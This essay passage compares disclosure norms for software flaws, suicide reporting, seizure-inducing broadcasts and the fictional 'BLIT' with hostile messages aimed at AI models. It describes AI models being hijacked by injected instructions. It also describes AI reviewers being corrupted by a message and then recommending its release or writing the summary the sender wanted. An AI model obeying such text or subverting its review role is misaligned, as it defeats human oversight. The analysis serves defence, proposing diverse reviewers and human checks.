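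The deadline soon caused a public quarrel. On 13 October 2014 Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw that let somebody with limited access to a Windows computer gain greater control of it. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 13 January 2015, its regular monthly date, and asked Google to wait. Google published on 11 January, 90 days after its report. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk by not waiting two more days. In February Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that had already scheduled a fix, and in 2021 it began allowing another 30 days for users to install one.

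The argument for a deadline is that the finder may not be the only person who knows about the flaw. If a criminal has a 5% chance of discovering it independently each month, the chance is 14% over three months and 71% over two years. Without a deadline, the maker might take two years to fix the flaw if the repair is expensive. Publication also lets users protect themselves, check whether they have already been attacked, and look for the same mistake in other programs. Once a repair is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so the finder can't protect people who never update their software by staying silent.

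Coordinated disclosure suits hostile texts written on Earth. Someone who finds a sentence that hijacks a popular AI model can report it to the developer, allow time to fix the problem, and then publish it so that other developers can test their models. However, a 90-day deadline makes sense only if the problem can be fixed in about that time. KataGo's developer has spent years on the ring attack without fully solving it. Blocking one wording of an injected instruction leaves thousands of others, so publication may help attackers more than defenders.

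Publishing an alien message would let many people look for a trap, and one careful reader might find one that everyone else had missed. But the discovery would protect only those who heard about it and believed it. Developers can, at least in principle, repair an AI that obeys hidden commands, but they have no similar way to change a human guard who wants to save his daughter.

### Reports of suicide

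News of a suicide can harm some readers. Bostrom cites the "Werther effect", named after the suicides among young men that followed Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. He treats it as a role model hazard, in which people imitate an example. The example can be fictional, as Werther was.

Modern evidence that news of a suicide can lead to others is strongest when the person was famous. In 2020 the suicide researcher Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and his colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the one or two months after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, but they found no clear effect from general reporting of suicide. In a country with 500 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean about 65 more deaths each month. Nearly everyone who saw the reports would be unharmed, so an editor who judged the danger by its effect on typical readers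 would miss it.

Guidelines for journalists allow them to report a suicide, but advise against prominent headlines, descriptions of the method and simplistic explanations of the motive, and recommend telling readers where to find help. The best-known evidence comes from Vienna, where suicides on the underground had increased during the 1980s amid dramatic newspaper coverage. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines in 1987, and the newspapers changed their reporting. Suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year, and stayed low.

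The numbers in Vienna were small, and no comparable city without guidelines served as a control. Unusually high numbers also tend to fall without any intervention. A later analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck covered all of Austria and estimated that the guidelines prevented about 81 suicides a year, with a margin of error from 13 to 149. This is good evidence for guidelines that burden newspapers very little, though it is weaker than the evidence that reports of celebrity suicides do harm.

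Some reports may even protect readers. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found lower suicide rates after articles about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whose friends dissuade him from killing himself. The result is only a correlation, but it supports Bostrom's point that more information is sometimes the best response to a hazard. Good examples had a similar effect on the language models that Tice and colleagues trained.

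### A flashing cartoon and a deadly picture

Reports of suicide affect readers through their meaning, but a signal can also do harm through its form. In 1997 Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that showed an explosion as rapidly flashing light. Bostrom reports that 5–10% of viewers had mild symptoms and that ambulances took 685 children to hospital. Mass anxiety may have caused some of the symptoms, but flickering light is known to trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The harm was accidental, and nobody reported lasting damage. Somebody later tried to cause such seizures deliberately over the internet, apparently with little success.

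Engineers can guard against this danger because they can describe it in numbers. The standard accessibility guidelines for websites allow no more than three flashes in any second, with exceptions for small or faint ones. A simple program can check a film against such a limit without analyzing the plot, and the film can't harm the program because the weakness is in human brains. Receivers of an alien message could filter out known dangers of form in a similar way, for example by displaying pictures without animation or converting text into a plain format that removes hidden characters, but no such limit exists for arguments or promises.

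In the science fiction writer David Langford's short story "BLIT", published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988, scientists have used computers to discover images that the human brain cannot process safely. Looking at one is enough to kill a person, who does not have to believe it or do anything else. A racist extremist stencils such an image on walls at night, wearing goggles that break up his view of it.

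No picture is known to do this to people. One simple pattern is also unlikely to kill everybody, because brains differ and animals evolved to survive an enormous variety of sights. Langford's premise that every reader shares the same weakness is closer to the truth for copies of one AI model, because they have identical weights.

### Which rules carry over

| Case | Who is harmed | Must the content be true? | Did somebody design the harm? | Must the reader act? | Can release be undone? | Who decides on release? |
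|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | People who catch an escaped or misused virus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Journals, with government advice |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Victims of a future weapon | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Officials and courts |
| Software flaw | People who use the software | Yes | Not usually | Yes | No, but a repair can remove the danger | The finder |
| Report of a suicide | A few vulnerable readers | No | No | Yes, against themselves | No, but its effect may fade | Editors |
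| 1997 broadcast | Some viewers | Truth is irrelevant | No | No | The harm is done, but editors can cut the scene | The broadcaster |
| "BLIT" | Everyone who looks | Truth is irrelevant | Yes | No | Only if someone removes every copy | The attacker |
| Hostile message to an AI | The AI, then people who depend on it | No | Yes | It must run, read or train on it | Not after wide copying | Whoever receives it first |

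In biology, nuclear physics and computer security, the danger is mainly that a reader may use the information to harm other people. Officials could therefore examine the material before deciding who else should see it. Department of Energy staff, for example, read Morland's article without being harmed by it. A hostile message to an AI harms its reader first, so an AI that reviews the message may recommend releasing it because the AI has already been corrupted.

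Using several reviewers helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of corrupting any given AI reviewer, and the receivers will release it only if all three reviewers approve. If the chances are independent, the message has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all three. If the reviewers are identical copies that read the message under the same conditions, that chance could be as high as 10%. The receivers would do better to use different models and have someone who hasn't read the message check the reviewers afterwards. No reviewer should also have the power to publish or run the message.

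The new American biology policy offers a better model than the bird flu dispute because it controls the dangerous step and doesn't depend on secrecy. For an alien program, the dangerous step is running it. Governments could refuse to fund running one without an independent review, much as they now refuse to fund certain experiments. This rule would be easier to evade than the biology policy because running a program doesn't require a laboratory.

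"Born secret" laws would work poorly for a repeating signal, because the transmitter would keep broadcasting it. They would also let people with an interest in secrecy decide whether to release it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from that access and tend to see publication as a threat. Turchin's small group of trustees would have the same problem, since outsiders could not tell whether the group was hiding a real danger or protecting its own position.

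The lesson from suicide reporting carries over more easily, because it concerns how people present a message. Researchers could announce that they had detected a message and describe it in their own words, without printing the sender's appeals in full or dramatising its threats. An AI could likewise receive a short summary instead of the original. But a summary protects later readers only if its writer is still trustworthy after reading the original. The original might corrupt an AI that summarises it, and the AI could then write the summary the sender wanted.
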